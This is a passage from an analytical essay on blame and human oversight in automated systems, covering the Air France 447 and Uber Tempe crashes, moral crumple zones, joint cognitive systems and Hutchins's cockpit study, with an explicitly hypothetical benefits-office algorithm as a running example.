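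One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, and the plane began to stall. A recorded voice called out "stall". Pointing the nose down to recover from a stall is a basic principle of flying. The plane was still above 30,000 feet more than a minute later, so the pilots had time to recover. Both junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring highly automated Airbuses, and loss of manual skill may partly explain their mistake.

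The controls made the situation worse. Neither pilot's stick showed the other's movements, so one pilot pushed forward while the other pulled back without either knowing. When the wings tilted far enough from the oncoming air, the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot began to lower the nose, which was the right thing to do, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

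Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane. French investigators listed the system's feedback and the crew's training and responses among the causes. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' loss of "cognitive control". The CNN story that Elish quotes mentioned the blocked sensors, but did not say until its second half that Airbus had known about the icing and was replacing the parts. Elish accepts that the pilots had enough information to react, but argues that the system's design and their training left them badly placed to use it.

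These two accidents show how operators can come to be blamed, but not how often this happens. Elish chose well-known cases and relied largely on American press coverage, and she also describes a counterexample. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The screen indicated that no dose had been delivered, so technicians gave it again. The New York Times attributed the overdoses to a "computer mistake", and patients sued the manufacturer. Elish thinks the technicians were not blamed because they could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain, and because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects moral crumple zones mainly after a sudden, highly publicised accident, when journalists need an explanation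 quickly.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car fitted with the company's self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

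| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discards its record of her movement at each change |
| 1.2 | The software works out that the car will hit her, and holds back braking for one second |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
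| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the car begins to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel |

The car was travelling at 39 miles an hour when it hit Herzberg. Uber's developers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, and because the software kept reclassifying her, it never predicted her path. The developers had added a one-second pause before hard braking to stop the car from reacting to false alarms. If a collision was still unavoidable after the pause, the software would not brake hard to soften the impact. The developers relied on the safety driver instead, but the software did not alert the driver when the pause began.

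The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its braking switched on. The simulated car missed her in 17 and struck her at less than ten miles an hour in the other three, though the simulated sensors worked perfectly.

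Vasquez's job was to watch the road and the system for hours, with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and to note unusual events on a tablet. Until about five months before the crash, Uber had put two people in each car, and the second took the notes. It switched to one person per car so that it could run more cars. Vasquez had ridden this route 73 times with the system driving. During the last trip she spent 34% of the time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds, while her phone streamed a television show.

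An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, so the NTSB concluded that Vasquez could probably have avoided the crash or lessened the impact. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* questions whether anyone should have to respond instantly. That is a fair objection to an alert that sounds 0.2 seconds before impact, but Vasquez's task was to watch the road without waiting for an alert. Either an attentive driver or a working Volvo brake alone would probably have saved Herzberg.

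The NTSB also examined how Uber ran the tests. Uber recorded each driver on camera but seldom checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it found that 18 drivers had broken its ban on phones, and it dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's recordings. The self-driving division had no safety department, and its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also served as safety manager.

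The board voted 3–0 that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It named Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of safeguards against their inattention as contributing factors. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's insufficient oversight. But its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the crash the last link in a long chain of decisions by an organisation that had not put safety first, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019). In IndustryWeek's account, *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019), he saw the failings of both the driver and the software as symptoms of that problem.

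An analysis on the website Visual Expert argues that the NTSB contradicted itself, since its own review of the research found that people are very poor at monitoring automation. The criticism has some force. If fixing either failure would have prevented the death, calling one the cause and the other a contributing factor is partly a matter of judgment. But under its rules, the NTSB does not assign fault or blame, and claimants can't use its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

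Others did assign blame. Within days of the crash, a newspaper quoted Tempe's police chief as suspecting that Uber would probably not be at fault. The local prosecutors had previously worked with Uber, so they passed the case to a neighbouring county. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney's Office (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and sent the case back. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

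At the sentencing, the prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had only one job, to keep her eyes on the road, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyer said that by leaving her alone in the car, Uber had made a crash a question of when, not if. The defence also said that she had been reading Uber's staff messages on a work phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She had first told investigators that she was using the tablet, but the car's data contradicted this. The case ended in a plea, so no jury decided which phone she was looking at. If it was the work phone, she was still distracted by messages from her employer.

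| Decision or action | Who controlled it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at a phone instead of the road | Vasquez | A guilty plea and three years' probation |
| Switching off the Volvo's braking and holding back Uber's own | Uber | No criminal charge; Uber changed the software |
| Leaving one driver alone and seldom checking the video | Uber | No criminal charge; Uber restored the second person and added live monitoring of drivers' attention |
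| Allowing road tests without a safety review | Arizona | NTSB recommendations |

### How observers divide the blame

Experiments with invented accidents can test whether people systematically blame operators more than machines, which three real accidents can't show. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) uses stories like this one. Hank's brakes fail as he drives towards a man in the road. He could swerve into an empty lane but decides not to. His car's software could override him but doesn't, and the man dies. The researchers call this a missed intervention, because the first driver makes a mistake and the second fails to correct it. In a bad intervention, the first driver makes the right choice and the second wrongly overrides it. The stories also differ in whether the person or the machine drives first.

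Awad, Rahwan and others later published experiments on the same question. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was the person or the machine. When both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less. Rahwan concludes in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* that the public, and perhaps courts, would tend to excuse the technology and therefore the carmaker. The researchers favour regulation from above, because juries setting standards case by case could show the same tendency.

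These results support Elish's claim but limit it. The participants blamed a machine when it alone had made a mistake, so they didn't simply favour machines. This fits the Therac-25, where the software was at fault, and the other three accidents, where operators had made mistakes of their own. But readers of a short story know exactly who could have done what, which is seldom clear after a real accident. The stories also leave out employers, so they can't show how readers would have divided the blame if they had known about Uber's staffing.

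Whenever a wrong recommendation passes a checkpoint in the benefits office, the algorithm has made a mistake and a caseworker has failed to correct it. People blame the machine less when a human has missed a chance to intervene. If the algorithm had refused the family with no reviewer, the same observers would probably have blamed it more.

### Passing responsibility down

Green argues that oversight laws let agencies adopt flawed algorithms with a false sense of security, and let vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the harm. An agency can promote an algorithm as more accurate than its staff, then answer critics by pointing out that staff make the final decision, as Allegheny County did with its child-welfare tool. Frontline workers then have to answer for a tool they didn't choose.

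Other writers see the same pattern outside government. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares AI with earlier technological disasters, warns that a "human in the loop" can shift liability to users and contractors while the companies that supply the AI disclaim responsibility for the harm. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) says blame may fall on frontline clinicians or safety drivers because they are often the easiest people to sue and because their failure to step in is usually the most noticeable part of the accident.

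Green's argument is about incentives and doesn't show that agencies usually escape blame. Patients sued Cigna over denied claims, although individual doctors had signed the denials. In Michigan, a class action over false fraud accusations led the state to change its process. Both cases came to light slowly and affected many people, which makes a pattern easier to see than one person's lapse. This fits Elish's expectation that moral crumple zones form mostly after sudden accidents. Laws can also place duties on organisations, as Article 26 of the EU's AI Act does for those that use high-risk systems.

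### Whether the blame fits the control

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control over an autonomous system. These conditions are useful for assigning blame because they depend on what people controlled, which may have little to do with who was closest to the system when it failed.

The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Drivers have a reason to stop for someone crossing the road, with or without a crosswalk. Uber's software could not reliably respond to that reason because its developers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. The car and an attentive driver together might have met the condition, so Uber's plan depended on the driver staying attentive.

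The tracing condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person who designed or operated the system, understands what it can do, and accepts responsibility for its effects. In Tempe, the outcome traces back to more than one person. Vasquez had three weeks of training, which covered the system's limits and pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber had told her not to use a phone, so it is fair to hold her responsible for looking away. She didn't decide to switch off the Volvo's braking or remove the second person, so blame for those choices belongs to whoever at Uber made them.

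According to *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, it would be unfair to hold the operator morally responsible for the failure if her role demanded too much of her or two of her duties conflicted. Vasquez had two duties that could conflict, watching the road and making notes on the tablet, but she was not making notes before the crash.

In the benefits office, a caseworker with 2.4 minutes for each claim can't do a three-minute payslip check on every one, so blaming her for a misread payslip would hold her responsible for an error she had little control over. The official who set the caseload had more control over it. Blaming the caseworker would be much more reasonable if she had 12 minutes and approved the claim without opening the file. Her signature would look the same in both cases, so the agency would need its staffing records to tell them apart.

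The two conditions have limits as a test of blame. They can identify several responsible people, but they do not determine how to divide the blame among them. An agency might also try to satisfy the tracing condition by naming a manager on a form, but that would not be enough unless the manager understood the algorithm and could change how the office used it.

### When the operator is at fault

Some operators deserve blame, and calling every operator a moral crumple zone could excuse carelessness. Elish writes that the actions of the staff at Three Mile Island contributed to the accident, but she objects to treating those actions in isolation. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on military teams of people and AI, also accepts that an operator may be partly to blame for a harm she could not have caused without the technology around her. It adds that operators who take the blame for a whole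 system's failure may suffer moral injury, which is lasting distress over a wrong they feel part of.

Of the three accidents, the label fits Three Mile Island best, because the operators acted on false readings. It fits the Air France pilots less well, since they had a correct warning but also controls that made it harder to follow. It fits Vasquez least, because she could see the road and broke a rule she knew, though it may still apply to the share of the blame that belonged to Uber. She and Uber can each be fully to blame for their own decisions, and the NTSB criticised both.

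Blaming the operator alone does little to prevent the next accident. Uber had dismissed nine drivers for using phones before the crash, but the driver who crashed was still using hers. Afterward, Uber put a second person back in the car, installed cameras that warn a driver who looks away for several seconds, and kept the Volvo's emergency braking on. It changed its radars' frequency so that they no longer interfered with the Volvo's system, and agreed with Volvo on which system takes priority. The threat of punishment may still deter some drivers from watching television, but it can't make people good at monitoring for hours when nothing happens.

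### When everyone is responsible

The opposite worry is that if responsibility belongs to the whole system, no particular person will have to answer for its failures. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands. Elish notes that Nissenbaum's example was the Therac-25, which involved so many programmers and executives that it was hard to identify the key individuals. A company could likewise use the system-level conception to call every failure systemic and punish nobody.

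What happened after Tempe partly justifies the worry. The NTSB described Uber's failings in detail, but the company faced no criminal charge, and only the safety driver was convicted. Someone who thinks the threat of prosecution keeps people careful could conclude that a system-level explanation let the people with the most control off lightly.

An organisation can share responsibility among several people and still make it clear who is responsible for what, if it records in advance who makes each decision. Uber's self-driving division had not done this. Its head of operations was also nominally in charge of safety, and it had no safety plan that assigned duties to particular people. Because it had not named anyone with both the job and the knowledge to object, it was harder to say afterwards who should have kept the second person in the car.

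The benefits agency could name the official who sets the caseload, the analyst who has to notice when refusals jump, and the manager who can suspend the algorithm. If the algorithm then misread one kind of payslip for a month, the caseworkers would be responsible for the files they had time to read but didn't. The analyst would be responsible for missing the rise in refusals, and the official for any caseload that left caseworkers too little time to read the files.

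## Joint cognitive systems: treating people and machines as one unit

The benefits agency can name who answers for the caseload, the refusal figures and each file. It also needs to know how these people and the algorithm together produce a decision. Researchers in cognitive systems engineering have studied such questions since the early 1980s. They treat the people and machines that perform a task together as one unit, a joint cognitive system, and ask how well the whole unit performs it.

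### What makes it one unit

Older research on people and machines dealt mainly with the body, such as whether an operator could reach a lever or read a dial. By the 1980s, automation had taken over much of the manual work and left operators to monitor, plan and handle faults, and computers were starting to propose decisions. Hollnagel and Lind argued that technology had produced systems too complex for either control theory (the mathematics of keeping a process on target) or human-factors research to deal with. They saw more promise in combining the study of human thinking with fields such as artificial intelligence.

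The name "cognitive systems engineering" has caused some confusion. *Engineering Cognitive Systems* (2017), a blog post, quotes Hollnagel as saying that it can mean either systems engineering from a cognitive point of view or the engineering of cognitive systems, including joint ones. On the first reading, the engineers who build the benefits agency's software would ask a psychologist to comment on the screen. On the second, they would design the caseworkers' job, the screen and the algorithm together, as Woods asked for in 1985.

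In their later books, Hollnagel and Woods define a joint cognitive system by its ability to keep control of a changing situation. Suppose a large employer changes the layout of its payslips and the algorithm starts to misread them. The benefits office keeps control if a person or an automatic alarm detects a rise in refusals among that employer's staff, and somebody then works out why and has the algorithm corrected. If the rise goes unnoticed, the office has lost control, even if its caseworkers are competent and check every file diligently.

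An analyst draws the boundary of the system around whatever the job involves, so the boundary depends on the question. To study how the office decides a single claim, she would include the caseworker, the file, the screen and the recommendation. To study the payslip fault, she would add the weekly figures, the person who reads them and whoever can change the algorithm. The employer would stay outside, because the office has to adapt to its payslips and can't redesign them.

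### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

The best-known study of such a unit, Edwin Hutchins's *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), examines the crew and cockpit of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80 airliner during landing. Hutchins, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and a qualified pilot, observed more than 100 flights from the cockpit over six years. His approach, distributed cognition, applies the questions psychologists ask about one mind to a group of people and their tools: how the group stores information, changes its form and passes it on.

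An airliner's wings are shaped for fast flight and give too little lift at low speed. Before landing, the crew extends panels called slats and flaps, which enlarge the wing and let the plane fly slowly without stalling. Each setting has a minimum safe speed that depends on the plane's weight. The plane may stall near the ground if the crew extends the panels too late, and the air strains the panels if they are extended too early. The crew therefore has to match several settings to several speeds during a busy part of the flight.

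One pilot flies the plane, and the other, whom we can call the assisting pilot, handles the radio, the checklists and the aircraft's systems. They deal with the speeds in this order:

1. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while the workload is still light, the assisting pilot reads the plane's weight from the fuel panel. If it is 121,600 pounds, this pilot opens a booklet at the card for 122,000 pounds, which lists the speeds for that weight.
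2. The assisting pilot puts the card where both can see it and reads the speeds aloud. The flying pilot repeats them.
3. Each pilot slides four small markers, called speed bugs, around the edge of their own airspeed dial. On this card they go to 227 knots (the slowest safe speed with the panels in), 177 (slats out), 152 (flaps at 15 degrees) and 128 (landing speed).
4. Ten to 15 minutes later the plane slows down and the needle moves towards the marker at 227. The flying pilot calls for the slats. The assisting pilot checks that the speed is right for them and moves the lever.

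By the last step, neither pilot has to recall or even read a number. The flying pilot only has to see that the needle is close to a marker and know which setting the marker stands for. The speeds are stored in several places at once, each with different strengths.

| Where the speeds are | How long they last there | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| The booklet of cards | The life of the aircraft | The crew finds the right speeds by finding the right weight |
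| The open card | Until someone turns the page | Either pilot can check the speeds, and the weight they belong to, at any time |
| The spoken numbers | A moment | The flying pilot can listen without looking away, and the assisting pilot can check the reply |
| The markers on two dials | This landing | Each pilot can compare their own dial with the other's |
| The pilots' own memories | Unknown | The pilots may notice that a number looks odd for a plane of this weight |

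Hutchins calls this process the cockpit's memory, because the crew creates a record inside the cockpit, keeps it there and uses it later to decide what to do. He objects to calling the markers a memory aid, because they change the pilot's task rather than the pilot's memory. Instead of remembering a number, reading a scale and comparing the two, the pilot judges whether two things are close together.

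A psychologist who tested only the flying pilot might find that he couldn't say what the slowest safe speed was with the slats out, and conclude that the landing was unsafe, although the marker was at 177 on both dials. If the pilot recited all four speeds perfectly but his assisting pilot had opened the booklet at the wrong weight, he would pass her test even though the speeds in the cockpit were wrong. Hutchins argues that a perfect theory of one person's memory would not explain how the crew gets the speeds right, though it would help to explain why the cockpit needs so many cards and markers.

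The checks also catch different mistakes. Pilots sometimes swap two digits when they copy a speed, and comparing the two dials would probably reveal that. It would not reveal a wrong card, because both pilots would have copied the same wrong numbers. But each card also shows the weight it is for, and the crew normally puts it a few inches below the fuel panel, which displays the plane's actual weight, so either pilot can notice that the two disagree. The pilots' errors overlap when they rely on the same card, and the fuel panel gives them evidence that the error has not affected.

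The engineers did not plan every part of this arrangement. On the final approach, a pointer that pilots call the salmon bug marks the target speed. Its base covers about ten knots on the dial, so when the needle touches any part of it, the pilot knows the plane is within five knots of the target. The assisting pilot has to call out any larger difference. The engineers chose that width so that the base would be easy to find and never hide more than one large tick mark, and they had not expected pilots to measure with it.

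A benefits office has a memory of this kind too. A caseworker may write on a folder that the claimant's son is in hospital, and a colleague may see the note two weeks later when the claim arrives late. If new software replaces the folder with a screen that shows only the recommendation, the office loses this information. Tests of the staff before and after the change would not detect the loss, because neither caseworker's memory has become worse.

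### Dividing tasks by who does them better

An older way to combine people and machines started with a list of what each does better, like the one the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues made in 1951. On such lists, people are usually better at improvising and using judgment, and machines at working fast and repeating actions without getting tired. A designer could break a job into tasks and give each one to whichever did it better. Engineers came to call these lists MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

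Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that refining the lists will not help, because the lists assume that a machine can take over a task without changing the rest of the job. In their view, automation changes what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They would replace the question of which tasks to give to people and which to machines with "How do we make them get along together?"

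Suppose the benefits agency's caseworkers spend eight minutes of each claim adding up payslips. A machine adds faster and more accurately, so under a Fitts list it would get the task, and managers would expect to save eight minutes a claim. But a caseworker who goes through every payslip also notices when one is missing, the hours dropped in March, or the employer's address has changed. When the machine does the adding, she either stops seeing these things or has to look for them deliberately. She also has the new task of judging whether the machine read the payslips correctly. Bainbridge had already pointed out that designers tend to leave people with whatever they can't automate. Those remaining tasks may also get harder, because the caseworker loses information she used to pick up while adding.

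The cockpit is another example. The flying pilot calls for each flap setting and the assisting pilot moves the lever. Hutchins thinks airlines probably divided the task this way so that the flying pilot could keep both hands on the controls, since the plane's nose tends to rise or fall as the flaps move. The division also means that a second person checks the speed before every change. Someone using a Fitts list would see that a motor could move the lever more reliably than a hand. But replacing the assisting pilot's hand with a motor could also remove the speed check, which would not appear on the list.

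Dekker and Woods object to the idea of simple substitution, which still leaves room for dividing work. The cockpit depends on a strict division of labour, and Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 preprint offers tentative evidence for dividing work. Woods also accepted in 1985 that an automated decision system is a reasonable solution when the problem is a dangerous environment. A list of human and machine strengths may still be a sensible place to start. Before moving any task, the designer then has to find out what other purposes it served, and the most direct way is to watch people work, as Hutchins did.

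### An answer to check or a tool for thinking

The disagreement about what a computer should be to its user is older than cognitive systems engineering. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces it to two visions from the 1960s. J. C. R. Licklider imagined people thinking with a computer as they would with a colleague whose abilities supplement their own. Douglas Engelbart imagined extending a person's abilities through a combination of tools, language, working methods and training, which already resembles a joint system. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who sees computers as tools, has recently asked designers to stop describing AI as a teammate.

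Woods was concerned with how control of a problem passes between person and machine. He saw several flaws in a computer consultant that controls the session and leaves the user to accept or reject its answer, and thought these flaws would remain even if the machine were usually right.

The user still answers for the outcome, but her only authority is to accept or reject what the machine recommends. If the consequences of wrongly overriding the machine are too severe for her, she will accept whatever it recommends. If she doesn't want to answer for decisions she didn't make, she may find reasons to reject everything. Woods called this a double bind. A human specialist who is called in usually takes on both the authority and the responsibility for the problem, but a caseworker's algorithm takes on neither, so the caseworker has to defend the refusal it produces.

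Another problem arises when the machine fails partway through a task. Woods quotes a description of software that lays out electronic chips. The program gives the designer no part in the work, then stops with five wires unconnected and leaves him to finish. He doesn't know why it put the other parts where it did, so he has to think through the whole layout himself. A caseworker who receives a recommendation marked "uncertain" is in a similar position if the screen shows none of the steps that led to it.

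Woods thought that users' reluctance to accept a machine's answers was very often a symptom of a badly designed partnership. Designers of the time often thought the problem was users who wouldn't accept good answers. Some suggested letting physicians enter the facts they considered important, even if the program ignored those facts. The benefits agency would be doing the same if it gave caseworkers a box for the claimant's reasons that the algorithm never read. Woods also found commercial reasons for poor explanations. Some developers feared that a series of explanations would help competitors copy the product, or that technicians who learned from the explanations would leave and set up on their own.

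To find out what good advice looks like, Woods turned to studies of people advising other people. Alty and Coombs had observed staff who helped university computer users. In the unsatisfactory conversations, the adviser took control, asked for particular facts, thought for a while and gave a solution with little explanation. The adviser usually solved a problem, but often a narrower one than the user had. In the better conversations, the user and adviser shared control and worked out together what the problem was. The user knew the task, the adviser knew the computer, and each learned enough about the other's field to contribute.

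A program that issues recommendations closely resembles the unsatisfactory adviser. A program modelled on the better adviser would answer the caseworker's questions, such as what the result would be if March were left out, which rule makes the claim late, or whether any document conflicts with the declared income. She would make the decision herself, while the program gave warnings and reminders and pointed out consequences along the way. Woods described early designs like this, including programs that criticise a plan the user has already made.

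This arrangement is harder to build and takes time to use. A caseworker with 2.4 minutes for each claim can't question a program about March, and if an agency bought such a tool without changing the caseload, probably nobody would use it. The caseworker also needs to know which questions to ask. Woods rejected the common assumption that users are incompetent, and expected the person and the machine to have partial, overlapping knowledge. An agency could reasonably ask whether this is true of a newly hired caseworker.

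A tool that provides information can also mislead people who rely on it too heavily, just as one that provides answers can. If the program never mentions that a hospital stay might excuse a late claim, the caseworker may not think to ask, which resembles the omission errors in Skitka's flight simulations. Woods's proposal changes what the person does with the machine's output, but the machine still has to be good, and somebody still has to measure the result.

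### Why a better algorithm can make a worse office

If people and machines form one unit, improving one part may not improve the whole. Woods summarised mathematical models, some of them his own, in which an automated system first judges a situation and a person then reviews its judgment. In these models, the person's review could make the results much better or much worse than the machine's alone. The outcome depended mainly on how readily the machine raised an alert, how busy the person was, and how she divided her attention.

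In the benefits office, the algorithm wrongly refuses 25 of the 1,000 weekly claims and wrongly grants 25. Suppose another algorithm is equally good at telling valid claims from invalid ones, but its developers have set it to refuse more readily. Under the bell-curve model used earlier, it would wrongly grant only about three claims and wrongly refuse about 137. On its own, it would make many more errors. The table shows how many errors remain each week if caseworkers review only the refusals. The present caseworkers correct 40% of wrong refusals and overturn 4% of right ones. The skilled caseworkers correct 90% and overturn 2%.

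| | Algorithm alone | With present caseworkers | With skilled caseworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present algorithm | 50 | 51 | 33 |
| Algorithm that refuses more readily | 140 | 97 | 23 |

The new algorithm nearly doubles the number of errors with the present caseworkers. It cuts errors by almost a third with skilled caseworkers, because it passes them nearly all the invalid claims and they can recognise the valid claims passed along with these. An agency that tested the two algorithms without people would always choose the present one, even if its caseworkers were skilled enough to make fewer errors with the new one.

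The number of errors isn't enough to make the choice either. The skilled caseworkers would have to review about 434 refusals instead of 300, so the same five people would have about 28 minutes for each instead of 40, and their skill might suffer. About 14 of the 23 remaining errors would be wrongful refusals, compared with about three of the 33 under the present algorithm. If a wrongful refusal is five times as bad as a wrongful grant, the present algorithm is better. These figures are invented, but they show why it makes little sense to judge the algorithm without considering who will use it, how much time they will have, and what they will use it for.

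Woods concluded from the models that the reviewer should treat the machine's output as evidence to weigh, like a witness's testimony, and not as a solution to accept or reject. Its value as evidence depends on how the machine is set. About 92% of the present algorithm's refusals are right, compared with about 68% of the other one's, but the screen would show the same word for both. A caseworker who moved from one office to the other without knowing this would give the refusals too much or too little weight.

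### Whether the boundary is arbitrary

Critics may object that an analyst can draw the boundary of a joint system anywhere. If the system includes only the caseworker and the screen, the error is attributed to both. But it could also include the manager who set the caseload, the minister who set the manager's budget, and the voters who elected the minister, and each would then share responsibility for the error. As with Manheim and Homewood's production line, the facts don't determine which description is right.

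*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) opens with a parable that raises a version of this objection. A man operates a machine by entering one number when the screen shows A and another when it shows B. One day he enters the A number when the screen shows B, and the machine blows up. Some people blame him. Enlightened people blame the managers and designers, who protest that they followed the rules of their profession, had deadlines and budgets, and couldn't have known. The enlightened people see some truth in this, and the parable ends with everyone talking at once.

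Part of the reply is that analysts in every field choose their boundaries, and some choices explain more than others. An analyst who left the speed cards out of an account of the landing could not explain how the crew gets the speeds right. Including the company that printed the cards would add nothing to an account of an ordinary landing, but it would matter a great deal if a batch had a misprint. So the question the analyst is asking limits where the boundary can sensibly go. Someone who wants to improve the benefits office also has a practical reason to stop at the people who can change something. The agency's director can change the caseload and the screen, but not the election result.

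This reply works better for design than for blame. Designers who disagree about the boundary can try both sets of changes and see which one reduces errors. Measurement can't settle a legal disagreement about the boundary when the dispute is over who should pay. Woods and his co-authors accepted something like this when they wrote that attributing an error to a person, team or organisation is a social and psychological process, not an objective, technical one.

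### Whether anyone can test it

A second worry is that the theory can explain any result. Whether an office does well or badly, the coordination of its parts can be given as the reason. The managers in the parable ask how anyone knows that the suggested changes "will be worth the fortunes required", and the enlightened people hesitate to answer. In *Toward a Theory of Complex and Cognitive Systems*, Hoffman and Woods (2005) asked whether the principles they and others had proposed for designing technology around people were only memorable advice. They accepted that the principles were tips but insisted that they were more than that.

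An experiment probably could not refute the broad claim that people and machines form one unit, which is closer to a decision about what to study. But the researchers who made it also made narrower claims, some of which can be tested. In 1985 Woods predicted that when a machine is right more often than its user, a user who accepts or rejects its answers would be unlikely to do better than the machine alone, and might do worse. Nearly 40 years later, Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis found that when an AI alone outperformed a person alone, adding the person lowered performance below the AI's by about half a standard deviation on average.

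The result fits Woods's prediction but doesn't confirm his explanation. He blamed how the work was shared, but people might also have lowered the score because they were worse at the task. To separate these explanations, a study would have to test the same people with the same AI in two arrangements, one where the AI delivers answers and one where it supports the person's own reasoning. Nearly all the systems in the 2024 analysis delivered answers, so the pooled data provide little evidence about his more hopeful claim that a better partnership would outperform either the person or the AI alone.

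Another way to test such claims is to build computer models of how people and machines work through a problem, compare the models with what happens in the field, and revise them, as Woods and Roth proposed in *Symbolic AI Computer Simulations as Tools for Investigating the Dynamics of Joint Cognitive Systems*. Researchers could also test Hutchins's account in a flight simulator. If the crew's memory for the speeds lies largely in the cards and markers, hiding these after the crew has set them should cause many more mistakes than distracting the pilots for a minute. If it lies mainly in the pilots' heads, the distraction should cause more mistakes.

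### What case studies can establish

Much of the evidence in this field comes from close observation of a few settings. Hutchins watched airline crews. *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine* (Roth, Bennett and Woods, 1987) studied technicians using an expert system, a program built to reason like a specialist, to find faults. *Behind Human Error* analyses incidents in operating theatres and reconstructs what a display showed as an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13. Researchers choose such cases because they are interesting or because something went wrong, so the cases can't show how common the problems are.

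Hutchins acknowledged the limits of his study. He gave a simplified account based on an airline's manual because he thought real recordings would bury readers in technical detail. He had no way to know how well the individual pilots remembered the speeds. He also never saw a crew fail to work out and set the approach speeds, so he didn't see how the arrangement breaks down or how often one check catches what another has missed. Other researchers have since studied memory failures in the cockpit. Pilots who fly more than one type of aircraft, for example, may carry a practised sequence of movements from one cockpit into another where it doesn't fit.

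A cockpit is also unusually easy to study this way. Regulators and airlines prescribe nearly every step, the crew says many of the steps aloud, and almost every flight repeats them. A benefits office has fewer fixed routines, and much of what a caseworker notices is never entered on a screen or mentioned to a colleague. An analyst looking for the office's memory would have to guess more.

Still, one good case can refute a general claim. The markers on the dial, for example, count against the idea that a group remembers only what its members remember. A case can also reveal something that nobody would have thought to measure, such as a check that is lost when a lever is removed. But only a comparison of the old arrangement with the new one can show whether a redesign based on that insight would reduce accidents or wrongful refusals, and by how much. Langer and colleagues report that, according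 to a talk at the 2025 Dagstuhl seminar, many of the supposedly new problems in overseeing AI are "not so new at all" to people who know this research. If so, the field has had decades to run more of these comparisons. *Behind Human Error* criticizes industry and regulators for taking little notice of the work it drew on, which may partly explain why such comparisons are scarce.

### Whether the system needs a mind

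The phrase "a cockpit remembers" can sound like a mistake, because it is the pilots who remember things, not a plastic marker. Few people would believe that a joint cognitive system exists in a benefits office if such a system had to have thoughts or experiences of its own.

Hutchins doesn't claim this. He calls his theory cognitive because it deals with how a group represents information, changes its form and passes it on. He uses "memory" to mean that the crew creates a record and later uses it. Readers who would rather keep the word for people could replace it with "record keeping" without changing the design advice. The crew would still need the card next to the fuel panel, and the caseworker would still need to see her colleague's note.

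The same restraint applies to responsibility. The Dagstuhl report includes a proposal by Langer, Sterz and others that oversight is effective only if the overseer has enough control over the system, enough knowledge of the relevant facts, and fitting intentions. Describing the office as one unit helps with the first two, because it shows where a caseworker's control and knowledge come from and how they could be lost. It doesn't help with the third, because an office has no intentions apart from those of the people in it. When a family wrongly loses its rent money, the analysis can show how the refusal got through, but a person must still take responsibility for it.

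## Redesigning the task so that people can judge

If people add little by accepting or rejecting finished answers, a designer can give them a different task. The benefits agency could change what a caseworker sees, when she sees it, and which claims reach her. The table shows how the main alternatives to the agency's current checkpoint would work.

| Design | What the caseworker sees first | What she does | What the machine contributes |
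|---|---|---|---|
| Present checkpoint | The claim and a recommendation | Approves, changes or rejects it | A complete answer, in advance |
| Cognitive forcing | The claim alone | Records an answer, then may revise it | Its own answer, after hers |
| Critic | The claim alone | Drafts a decision, then considers objections | Objections to her draft |
| Divided task | The claim, with some of the work done | Does the rest | Certain parts, such as adding up income |
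| Case routing | Only the claims the machine passes on | Decides those | Decisions on all the others |
| Evidence display | The relevant documents and any conflicts between them | Weighs them and decides | The search, without a verdict |

An agency can combine several of these.

### When the machine proposes first

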